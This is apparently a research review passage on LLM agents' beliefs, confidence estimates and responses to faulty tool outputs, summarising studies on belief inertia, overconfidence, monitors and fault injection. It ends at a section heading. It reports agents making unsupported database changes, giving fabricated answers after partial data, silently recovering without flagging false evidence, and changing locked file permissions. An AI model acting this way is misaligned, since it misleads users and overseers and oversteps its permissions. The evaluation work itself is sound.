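### Seeing a knife and still searching for one

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored the observation it had just received. For example, an agent looks at a countertop, gets back a list of objects that includes a knife, and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. The cases came from two agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household environment. One was trained to imitate example runs and the other was trained with reinforcement learning.

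They probed the relevant belief with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, placed after the text of the run so far. The belief value was the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", minus the same difference when the question came with no run before it. They flipped the sign where necessary so that a positive value always meant a correct belief. They probed at three points:

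- Before the action, the value was near zero, so the agent had no strong view.
- After the action but before the observation, the value was strongly negative. The agent had formed a confident and wrong expectation of the result.
- After the observation, the value rose slightly but stayed negative.

They call this belief inertia. The belief did move in the right direction, but not enough to change which answer the agent favored.

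The researchers selected 100 cases in which the agent had ignored the observation, so its wrong belief at the last point is largely expected, and the cases can't show how often inertia occurs. The timing is more informative because the agent was undecided before it acted, so its error came from assuming what the action would do rather than from a long-held belief.

When the researchers added a description of the true state to the agents' context, the belief value became positive and the agents succeeded more often on these cases. This shows that the agents could act on the facts when given them in plain words. It is weaker evidence that the wrong belief caused the failures, since the description may contain other useful information.

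One proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write what it expects its last action to have done, compare this with the observation, and then rewrite a summary of the environment. With prompting alone, it raised success by an average of 3.3 percentage points across ALFWorld and two similar benchmarks. The success rate of DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct, a common scaffold in which the model reasons before each action, rose from 47.6% to 49.8% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Training small models to follow the procedure helped more, by 10.4 points on average. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 70.8% to 79.1% on the same tasks.

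It isn't clear that the gain comes from comparing a prediction with the result. According to the paper's formulas, the observation is already in the prompt when the model writes its expectation, so the expectation isn't a true forecast. The method also replaces the long history with a short summary, which could help by itself. But the method did better than a version that wrote a summary directly. It also did better than repeated reflection (49.8% against 46.3%), even though reflection used slightly more reasoning tokens. Belief values on the 100 cases were positive after the procedure, but the agent had just written the belief into its own context.

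### Corrupted evidence and silent recovery

A more direct test is to give an agent false evidence. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, started with successful runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The experimenters replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

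The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged runs. In 54.8% of judged runs, they were correct but did not say that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in 32.7% they were correct and acknowledged the problem. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. The agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but they usually missed fluent false statements.

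A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent revised a belief. The experiment included only questions that the agent had already answered correctly once, so it may have known the answer from training and never believed the false output. It could also have found the right fact in a later search without comparing it with the wrong one. If the agent never mentions the false output, that doesn't show whether it believed it, because a model can discount a result without saying so.

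False evidence can also overturn a correct belief. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images, and collected an answer before and after each tool call. When the first answer was right and the tool output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Some such reversals are unavoidable, because an agent that usually gets good results from a tool should sometimes trust it over a correct first answer. To show that an agent trusts a tool too much, an evaluator would also need to know how reliable the tool was and how sure the agent had been.

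Whether silent recovery is a fault depends on who relies on the run. It does no harm to someone who only wants the answer to a trivia question. But the engineer who maintains the search tool never learns that it returned something false, and the next agent may not recover from the same error. An auditor finds an uncorrected false statement alongside a conclusion that contradicts it. A monitor that looks for admissions of error will miss most of these recoveries, since 63% of the correct runs contained no such admission.

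The case for calling it a fault is strongest when the agent changes something. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes tests on airline customer-service tasks in which a lookup fails just before the agent needs its result to justify a database change. Agents sometimes completed the task anyway, making changes without support from a successful lookup or a permitted user statement. Such a run would pass a check of the final database state even if the agent had guessed.

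### Whether the measured belief drives the action

All of these results depend on measuring the models' beliefs correctly. Akke and colleagues cite *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) to note that models don't fully put their beliefs into words, so they also inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose. The inferred beliefs agreed fairly well with the judge's readings (a correlation of 0.76) and showed the same over-reaction. Some of this agreement arises because the judge could often see the final choices in the model's reasoning. Even so, in 35% of batches the model left out an option that the judge had rated as the model's top candidate.

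The models considered exploring new options in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they intended to explore did not correlate with how far their choices were from experiments already tried.

Sobotka and colleagues found that, in about 95% of their repeated games, choosing the best action given the model's own internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, although its internal beliefs were accurate enough to achieve nearly all of it. The models also favored whichever action was labeled A, regardless of their beliefs. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to shift a belief, play moved toward the expected strategy in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

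The beliefs the models stated when asked were usually less accurate than the internal ones, and the models failed to act on those as well. The gap is smaller in newer models. With GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened when the researchers added a third.

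## Asking an agent for its chance of success during a run

The most direct way to estimate an agent's chance of success is to ask the model for a number partway through the run. The scaffold's developer has to choose how to collect the number, which copy of the model to ask, and what to ask about. Researchers have made these choices differently, so their results are harder to compare than they look.

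### How, whom and what to ask

The method that takes the least compute is to have the agent write its confidence as part of each step. Li and colleagues did this by adding a confidence field to every tool call. The alternative is to ask the model separately after the step. This takes more compute because the model has to read the run again, but it can leave the run itself unchanged. A confidence estimate that the agent writes during the run stays in its context and may influence its later actions and estimates.

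A separate question can also go to a second copy of the model, which reviews the run. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes among its baselines one where the agent states its confidence at the end of its own run and one where a fresh call to the same model reads the run and scores it.

A reviewer may judge an agent's actions less leniently than the agent does. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears to be their own than when the same action has a neutral label. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, which are the ones an agent normally judges during a run.

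The wording matters too, because questions that sound alike can have different right answers:

- Will this step return something useful?
- Will the current approach lead to the right answer?
- Will the task succeed, allowing for any later change of approach?

An agent that is about to abandon a hopeless approach could correctly give that approach a 10% chance of success and the whole task 60%. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues asked whether the step would be useful, but compared the answers with the final outcome. They also asked Qwen3.5-122B about its current approach, once within the step and once in a separate call, and the pattern over the run was similar each time. None of these questions allowed for a change of approach, which an estimate of success on the whole task must do.

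### Coding agents that grew more confident

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents for their chance of succeeding at the whole task. They ran ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which require the agent to fix a reported issue by editing a code repository. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls per task, which was rarely too few.

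After every call, a message told the agent how many calls it had used and asked for the percentage chance that it would resolve the issue with its remaining calls. After submitting its work, the agent gave a final estimate of whether the edits had succeeded. The instructions told it to try its best but said that it was being evaluated on the accuracy of its estimates.

Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. When an agent submitted early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to step 70, so these trends weren't caused by runs dropping out of the average.

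The Sonnet models' ability to separate successful runs from failed ones first improved, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which raised the AUROC. It rose more slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising and closed much of the gap. Several of the models separated the two groups significantly better when they looked back at their submitted work.

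Except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the OpenAI models improved step by step. The gain in AUROC from the first estimate to the one after submission was statistically significant for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Reasoning models were no better than the other models, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and AUROC. The researchers had expected them to do better because their training might encourage them to correct course.

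### A reviewer that lost confidence

Confidence moved the other way in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026). The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model worked on the task. A second copy, which could read files but not run or change anything, received the run up to a certain point and estimated the chance of success. Its prompt suggested considering, for example, whether the approach was sound and whether the agent seemed confused.

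| Model (success rate) | Share of run completed | Average confidence | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 25% | 87% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 67% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
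| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 25% | 58% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 37% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 17% | 0.52 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration improved a lot in the last part of the run because it lowered nearly all its estimates, which brought their average closer to the success rate. But its AUROC never rose above 0.53, so stopping the runs with the lowest estimates would have been little better than stopping runs at random. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates too far, and by the 75% point they were too low on average.

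Confidence fell in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". At every point, average confidence in the runs that would succeed was within five percentage points of that in the runs that would fail. Claude's confidence fell further in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones, so a rule that treated a steep drop as a warning would have tended to flag successful runs. That difference was only just statistically significant, and the other two models showed no clear relationship between the size of the drop and the outcome.

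Gemini's AUROC did rise, from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 of the 100 tasks. For estimates that Claude made before starting the same tasks, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78. The results are enough to show that the reviewers were overconfident early on, but intervals this wide are not enough to rank the models or identify the best point in a run to ask for an estimate.

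### Why the two drifts differ

A rational agent's average confidence over a fixed set of runs shouldn't drift up or down, so the estimates in both studies were flawed. The studies differ in so many ways that it is unclear why their estimates drifted in opposite directions.

Kaddour and colleagues also showed reviewers the completed patch, but not the run that produced it, and asked for the chance of success. The average estimates were 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. Claude's estimate was 44 points higher than at the 75% mark of the run, on the same tasks. Reviewers seem to have marked partial runs down for being unfinished.

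Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, included each agent's estimate at submission in the averages for all later steps. An agent submits when it thinks it is done, so those estimates are likely to be high. Their averages for late steps therefore include many estimates of finished work, while the mid-run figures of Kaddour and colleagues include none. This difference could make the average estimate rise in one study and fall in the other even if the models behaved identically.

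The choice of whom to ask may also contribute. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own work, so self-attribution could have inflated its answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a reviewer and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. The prompt's wording can change average confidence, since the final reviewer also became less confident when told to look for bugs.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether models favor patches from their own family, using 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both gave higher estimates to GPT's patches, which succeeded more often in the full set of tasks, so the check gives little reason to think either model was favoring its own. It didn't test whether a reviewer is more lenient when it believes it wrote the patch.

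The tasks and models differed as well. SWE-bench Pro is harder, and an agent partway through a large change may appear to be off track even when it isn't. Barkan and colleagues tested older models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To separate these explanations, someone would need to ask the agent and a second copy of it the same question at the same steps of the same runs.

### When confidence becomes informative

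In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported how well stated confidence separated successes from failures at each stage of a run. They tested five open-weight models on three research benchmarks. BrowseComp asks for obscure facts that take persistent web searching to find, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields. The agents could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run, and each model tried every question eight times.

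Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC of stated confidence was at most 0.60 halfway through the run. It was still below 0.70 at the 90% mark, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. For three of the models, the researchers also ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Halfway through those runs, confidence was already fairly informative:

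| Model | Tasks | AUROC at 20% | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Terminal-Bench | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

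On the research tasks, none of four measures based on the probabilities that the model assigns to its words predicted success better than stated confidence at the halfway point, and neither did classifiers that combined all five signals. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. Kimi K2.6, the largest model and the most successful at the tasks, had the highest halfway AUROC, 0.67, but among the other models neither size nor success rate predicted AUROC.

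Low confidence is a more reliable sign of failure at the end of a run than halfway through. Suppose a monitor flags every research run with confidence below 80%. Halfway through, it would catch 62% of the failures, but only 68% of the runs it flagged would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, it would catch only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the runs it flagged would be failures. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using the final number to decide whether to restart, instead of interrupting a run because of an early one.

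The final estimates rank runs very well, but they still can't serve as probabilities without correction. Their expected calibration error was 0.34, down from 0.46 halfway through the runs but still large. A developer with records of past runs could correct the scale, as in the earlier example of agent C.

### Do changes of direction explain the late jump?

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one of their examples, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It rated its first two searches at 70% and 65%. It then twice changed which clues it searched for, and its confidence fell to 55%, but the new combination of clues led it to the right person. The falling confidence was a poor guide to the outcome because it reflected lines of search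 that the agent was about to give up.

To count such switches, the researchers searched the runs for phrases like "let me try a different approach". In a check against human annotations of 200 runs, this method found about three quarters of the switches and almost never flagged a false one. It detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run.

If the explanation is right, confidence should become more informative once the agent has settled on its final direction, and it did. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark in the five steps before the last detected switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

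Task difficulty, rather than path switching, could explain this pattern if hard tasks both make agents switch more and make their early confidence less reliable. To check, the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how many of the eight attempts at each question succeeded. On hard questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it. It rose from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium questions and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. Since the rise occurred at all three difficulty levels, difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

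A more serious problem is that steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run. By then the agent has gathered more evidence, so its confidence might have improved just as much without a switch. A better test would compare runs that switched late with runs that didn't, at the same distance from the end.

The comparison between benchmarks also only partly supports the explanation. Terminal-Bench had far fewer detected switches than BrowseComp, an average of 2.1 per run, and its halfway AUROC was higher, as the explanation predicts. But Humanity's Last Exam had fewer still, an average of 1.3, with a switch in only 37% of runs compared with 50% on Terminal-Bench. If the number of switches determined how informative halfway confidence is, it should have been at least as informative on Humanity's Last Exam, but Li and colleagues describe it as weak there and on the other two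 research benchmarks. Their AUROC figures cover only runs of at least 11 steps, which may contain more switches than the average run, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that something else about command-line work makes early confidence more useful.

One possibility, which the researchers also raise, is that commands change files and settings. An early mistake can therefore constrain everything the agent does afterward, while a bad web search leaves the files and settings unchanged. Another possibility is that computers often reject wrong commands, but search engines rarely reject wrong queries.

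### Search tools and code tools

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of tool affects overconfidence. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one given instructions for using a tool, and one trained with reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for math problems. They then averaged each version's stated confidence in its answers to the questions that all three got wrong.

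| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using a search engine made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using a code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A code interpreter reports syntax errors and crashes, which give the model some signs that its work has gone wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, and the model may treat getting any results as support for its answer.

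The experiment changed both the tool and the subject matter, so differences between math and trivia questions could explain part of the gap. A confidence of 87% in a wrong answer is also still too high. Lower confidence in wrong answers doesn't by itself make the numbers useful, because confidence in right answers may have fallen too. On the two AIME sets, the trained code agent's AUROC was about 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The trained search agent scored 0.60 on both of its sets.

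Xuan and colleagues measured confidence in final answers from one small model, so the result may not hold for estimates made during a run. The Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested could run code after every edit, but their confidence still rose on tasks they were failing. Code that runs without an error may raise an agent's confidence as much as a page of search results does. Zhang and colleagues found that the measurements also depend on how obvious failure is in a task. They left ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, out of their main comparison because agents could recognize failure there so easily that simple self-reports already did very well.

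### How a pooled AUROC misleads

Almost all the AUROC figures so far come from pooling runs on many different tasks, and they can be high even when confidence doesn't help predict which attempts at the same task will succeed. Suppose an agent rates each of ten attempts at an easy task at 0.9 and succeeds nine times, then rates each of ten attempts at a hard task at 0.3 and succeeds once. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although the ratings don't distinguish successes from failures within either task.

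The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 81 pairs, the ratings tie in 18, and the failure has the higher rating in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90. But every attempt at the same task has the same rating, so the AUROC within each task is 0.5 and the ratings can't be used to tell which attempts are going well.

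Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that this problem is real, using nearly the same example. They tested five models on math and science questions, without tools, and measured certainty from the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. For every model, all four measures were better at identifying questions the model usually gets right than at picking out the right answers among several attempts at the same question. With gpt-oss-20B, the measures were near chance at picking out right answers. Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while information about whether the response was correct was weaker and appeared mostly near the end.

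Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, proposes four comparisons that separate these abilities in agents. Each is an AUROC in which every step of a run counts as a success or failure according to how the run ended. They differ in which steps they compare:

- Pooled: any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run.
- Between-task: the same steps, but with each step's confidence replaced by the average for its task. All that remains is how well the agent ranks tasks.
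- Within-task: steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task. This cancels out differences in difficulty but can use only tasks with both outcomes.
- Depth-matched within-task: steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task and at the same step number.

Step numbers matter because failed attempts often last longer. In Hathidara's ALFWorld runs, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but fewer than 6% of its steps belonged to successful ones. Someone who knew only that a step came late in a run could guess that the run would fail. Hathidara therefore calculated what the AUROC would be if the agent's confidence simply went down by the same amount at every step, whatever happened. These are the results for two models without any training in stating confidence:

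| Steps | Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Step number alone (7B / 14B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Pooled | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| All | Between-task | 0.88 | 0.74 | – |
| All | Within-task | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| All | Depth-matched | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| First three | Pooled | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| First three | Between-task | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |
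| First three | Within-task | 0.61 | 0.46 | – |

The 7B model's pooled figure of 0.74 is lower than a step counter's 0.82. With difficulty and step number both held fixed, the model's figure is 0.63, only a little better than chance. In the first three steps, both models ranked tasks well but could tell a good attempt from a bad one only weakly or not at all. The within-task figures for those steps come from only about 20 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts.

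Even the ranking of tasks depended on feedback from the environment. In a separate check where the 7B model always chose its most likely output, it gave a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. Hathidara then trained the models to state better estimates. In ALFWorld, most of the improvement was in recognizing hard tasks sooner.

The comparison that matters depends on the decision. The between-task figure measures how well confidence ranks tasks, which matters when choosing which tasks to give to a person. The within-task figure matters when choosing among several attempts at one task. The depth-matched figure matters for a rule that stops an attempt at step 20 if it is going badly, because the rule is applied to every attempt at the same step.

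The coding studies can't provide the last two figures because each model attempted each task only once. Any AUROC above 0.5 in them could come entirely from telling easy issues from hard ones. The same may be true of the Terminal-Bench result. If its tasks vary more in difficulty than the research questions do, confidence could be more informative halfway through even if the agent has no better sense of how its attempt is going. Li and colleagues' grouping of BrowseComp runs by difficulty comes closest to a within-task comparison. In those groups, the AUROC just before the last switch was between 0.49 and 0.57.

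Measuring progress as a share of the run creates a related problem. An agent at step 15 doesn't know whether it is halfway through or nearly done, so a live system can't use a rule based on the halfway point. The halfway point also reveals the run's length. It comes at step 30 in a 60-step run and step 6 in a 12-step run, so anyone reading the first half of each can tell which run will be longer.

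This complicates another result from Li and colleagues. They had a different model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. The monitor may well have detected that the agent was stuck, but a longer run also has room for more failed searches in its first half. If failed runs are longer in BrowseComp too, some of the monitor's halfway lead could come from length alone. Comparing runs at fixed step numbers would show how much.

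## Which tool failures agents notice and which they accept

An agent can adjust its estimate of success after a bad tool result only if it notices that the result is bad. To find out when agents do this, researchers inject faults. They place a program between the agent and its tools that makes a chosen call fail or return a wrong value, then record what the agent does next.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

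In an early version of this experiment, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave 300 arithmetic problems to five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, along with a calculator's output. They had altered the output by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign, so that 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The models did far worse than with no calculator, in some cases by 47%. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it, although warning them that the tool could be wrong helped most of them.

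This is only partly because the models can't spot the errors. When given no warning and asked only to accept or reject each output, half of which were wrong, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% correctly. Command-R, the weakest model, judged 62% correctly. The larger models even recognized most of the wrong outputs on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

Whether a model rejected a wrong number depended more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on the size of the error. If the right answer is 123, then 119 is off by only 4 but differs in two characters, while −123 is off by 246 and differs in one. All five models also rejected wrong numbers much less often when the right answer was above a million. A person checking a sales total would worry most about its size, so these models were not checking plausibility the way a person would.

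### Wrong values in the middle of a task

An agent on a long task has to notice a wrong value while it is working on something else, without being asked to accept or reject each result. In October 2026, Kraishan measured how often agents do this in 1,920 runs of 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, placing trades and managing files. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version with extended reasoning and one without.

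A fifth of the runs had no fault. In the others, the injection program was set to disrupt one call with a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. The wrong values kept the type and shape of the real ones. For example, a number might be changed by 20 to 60 percent, or a list might be missing an item. Later calls worked normally.

A judge model assessed whether the agent had noticed a fault by reading the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human reader on 86% of a sample of 92 runs.

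| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults, with almost identical rates for the three kinds. Each kind calls for a different response, so the similar rates suggest that the agents were reacting to the error message, which wrong values don't have. Timing doesn't explain the gap between loud faults and wrong values, because timeouts and wrong values typically arrived at the same step.

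Even when the call had succeeded (first row), agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs, so some agents that received a wrong value (last row) would have reported a problem anyway. If agents report false problems at the same rate whether or not the value is wrong, they noticed the corruption itself in only about 44% of runs, since 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.44 is roughly the observed 0.59. The same correction lowers the figure for loud faults only to 88%.

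These rates measure what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a wrong value but said nothing counts as having missed it, and one that complained about the wrong thing can count as having noticed. Agents also can't detect some wrong values without checking another source. A fuel level higher than the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, but a share price that is 20% too high may look ordinary.

Other kinds of wrong value may be harder to spot than the ones Kraishan used. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes outdated information and products that are nearly identical to the right one.

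### Why recovery needs a fault-free comparison

After a timeout, 59.6% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because the models' outputs vary from run to run. The drop of about 4 percentage points after a timeout is within this normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly made recovery less likely.

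Kraishan compared each model with itself so that a model that can't do a task doesn't count as failing to recover. This measure is noisy because a model can end in different states on two runs even without a fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning ended in the same state in 84.4% of fault-free pairs, but three of the other five models did so in only 41.7%, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Matching states also don't mean the model succeeded, since it may have made the same mistake twice.

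The measure is especially likely to count a run as recovered when the injected fault is a wrong value. The injection program changed only what the agent read and left the environment as a successful call would have. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user has changed nothing in the environment, so the run can still count as recovered. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found a similar gap with faults copied from production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

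Kraishan found that agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of the runs where they didn't. These figures don't show clearly whether noticing helps, because they combine different types of fault. Agents usually noticed a missing tool but often couldn't work around it, and they often overlooked wrong values that had little effect on the end state.

Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault, which would turn a 50% chance into 60%. When Kraishan also held the model fixed, the ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the link therefore arises because some models are better at both noticing and recovering. The study can't show that making an agent notice more faults would make it recover more often.

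After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the type of fault. Fewer than 2% of runs contained three identical calls, so agents rarely got stuck in a literal loop. Kraishan didn't measure how often agents repeated calls to a tool in fault-free runs, so some of the repetition may be normal behavior.

### When the agent's answer is false

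A better test for wrong values is to check the agent's answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) did this in November in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, using 30 tasks on a real file system and database, plus a local web server. Every task had another route to the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs.

A judge model compared each final answer with the known truth and labeled it correct, false or an honest failure, meaning the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result. Two other judge models agreed on 94% of these labels, but had agreed on only 67% when asked to classify the agent's behavior in more detail, for instance as a retry loop or a drift away from the goal.

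| Fault | Can a retry work? | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | No | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | No | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | No | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
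| Not found | No | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run with partial data, a file read returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications, but this agent did its arithmetic correctly on incomplete data, much like the agent in the sales run. The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault had nothing to cut or alter.

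DeepSeek-V4 ended 5.5% of its runs with a false answer, while the other models did so in between 18.7% and 25.9% of theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but gave more than three times as many false answers.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their analysis, fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in false answers and the model explained 3.8%. Both shares are small, and the comparison depends on which four models and nine faults they chose. They also don't report how often agents gave false answers in the 360 fault-free runs, so some of the false answers may be ordinary mistakes.

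### The same failure with different content

The nine faults differ in many ways, including which tool they affect and whether a retry can succeed. So Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the faulted call returned, and kept the tool, the point of failure and the response to retries the same. All four models attempted 27 tasks three times with each version of the returned content.

| What the call returned | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
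| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the strongest evidence in either study that plausible content causes the problem. Honest failures were about equally common in all three conditions, so the additional false answers with partial data mostly replaced correct ones. Agents that learned the data was unavailable often found it another way, but those that received half of it had no apparent reason to look. The effect appeared in all four models. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the refusal. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, at 37% and 33%.

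A refusal usually didn't stop agents here, so the high rate of honest failure after a permission error in the main experiment needs a different explanation. The operating system had locked those files, and the agents weren't allowed to change the permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. The experiment counts unlocking a file as recovery, but in a real organization someone may have locked it on purpose.

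*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool library ToolUniverse, argues that the agent, the tool, or the software connecting them may be responsible for a silent failure. A tool's maintainers could therefore test it on its own and find nothing wrong.

It is less clear how often quiet faults happen in normal use. *Outcome Monitors* ran an automatic detector on 53,078 recorded responses from public tools and flagged 0.8% of them. But the detector also flagged 1.4% of results in artificial workflows that contained no faults, so we can't use its flags to estimate how common real faults are.

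### Most false answers didn't follow repeated retries

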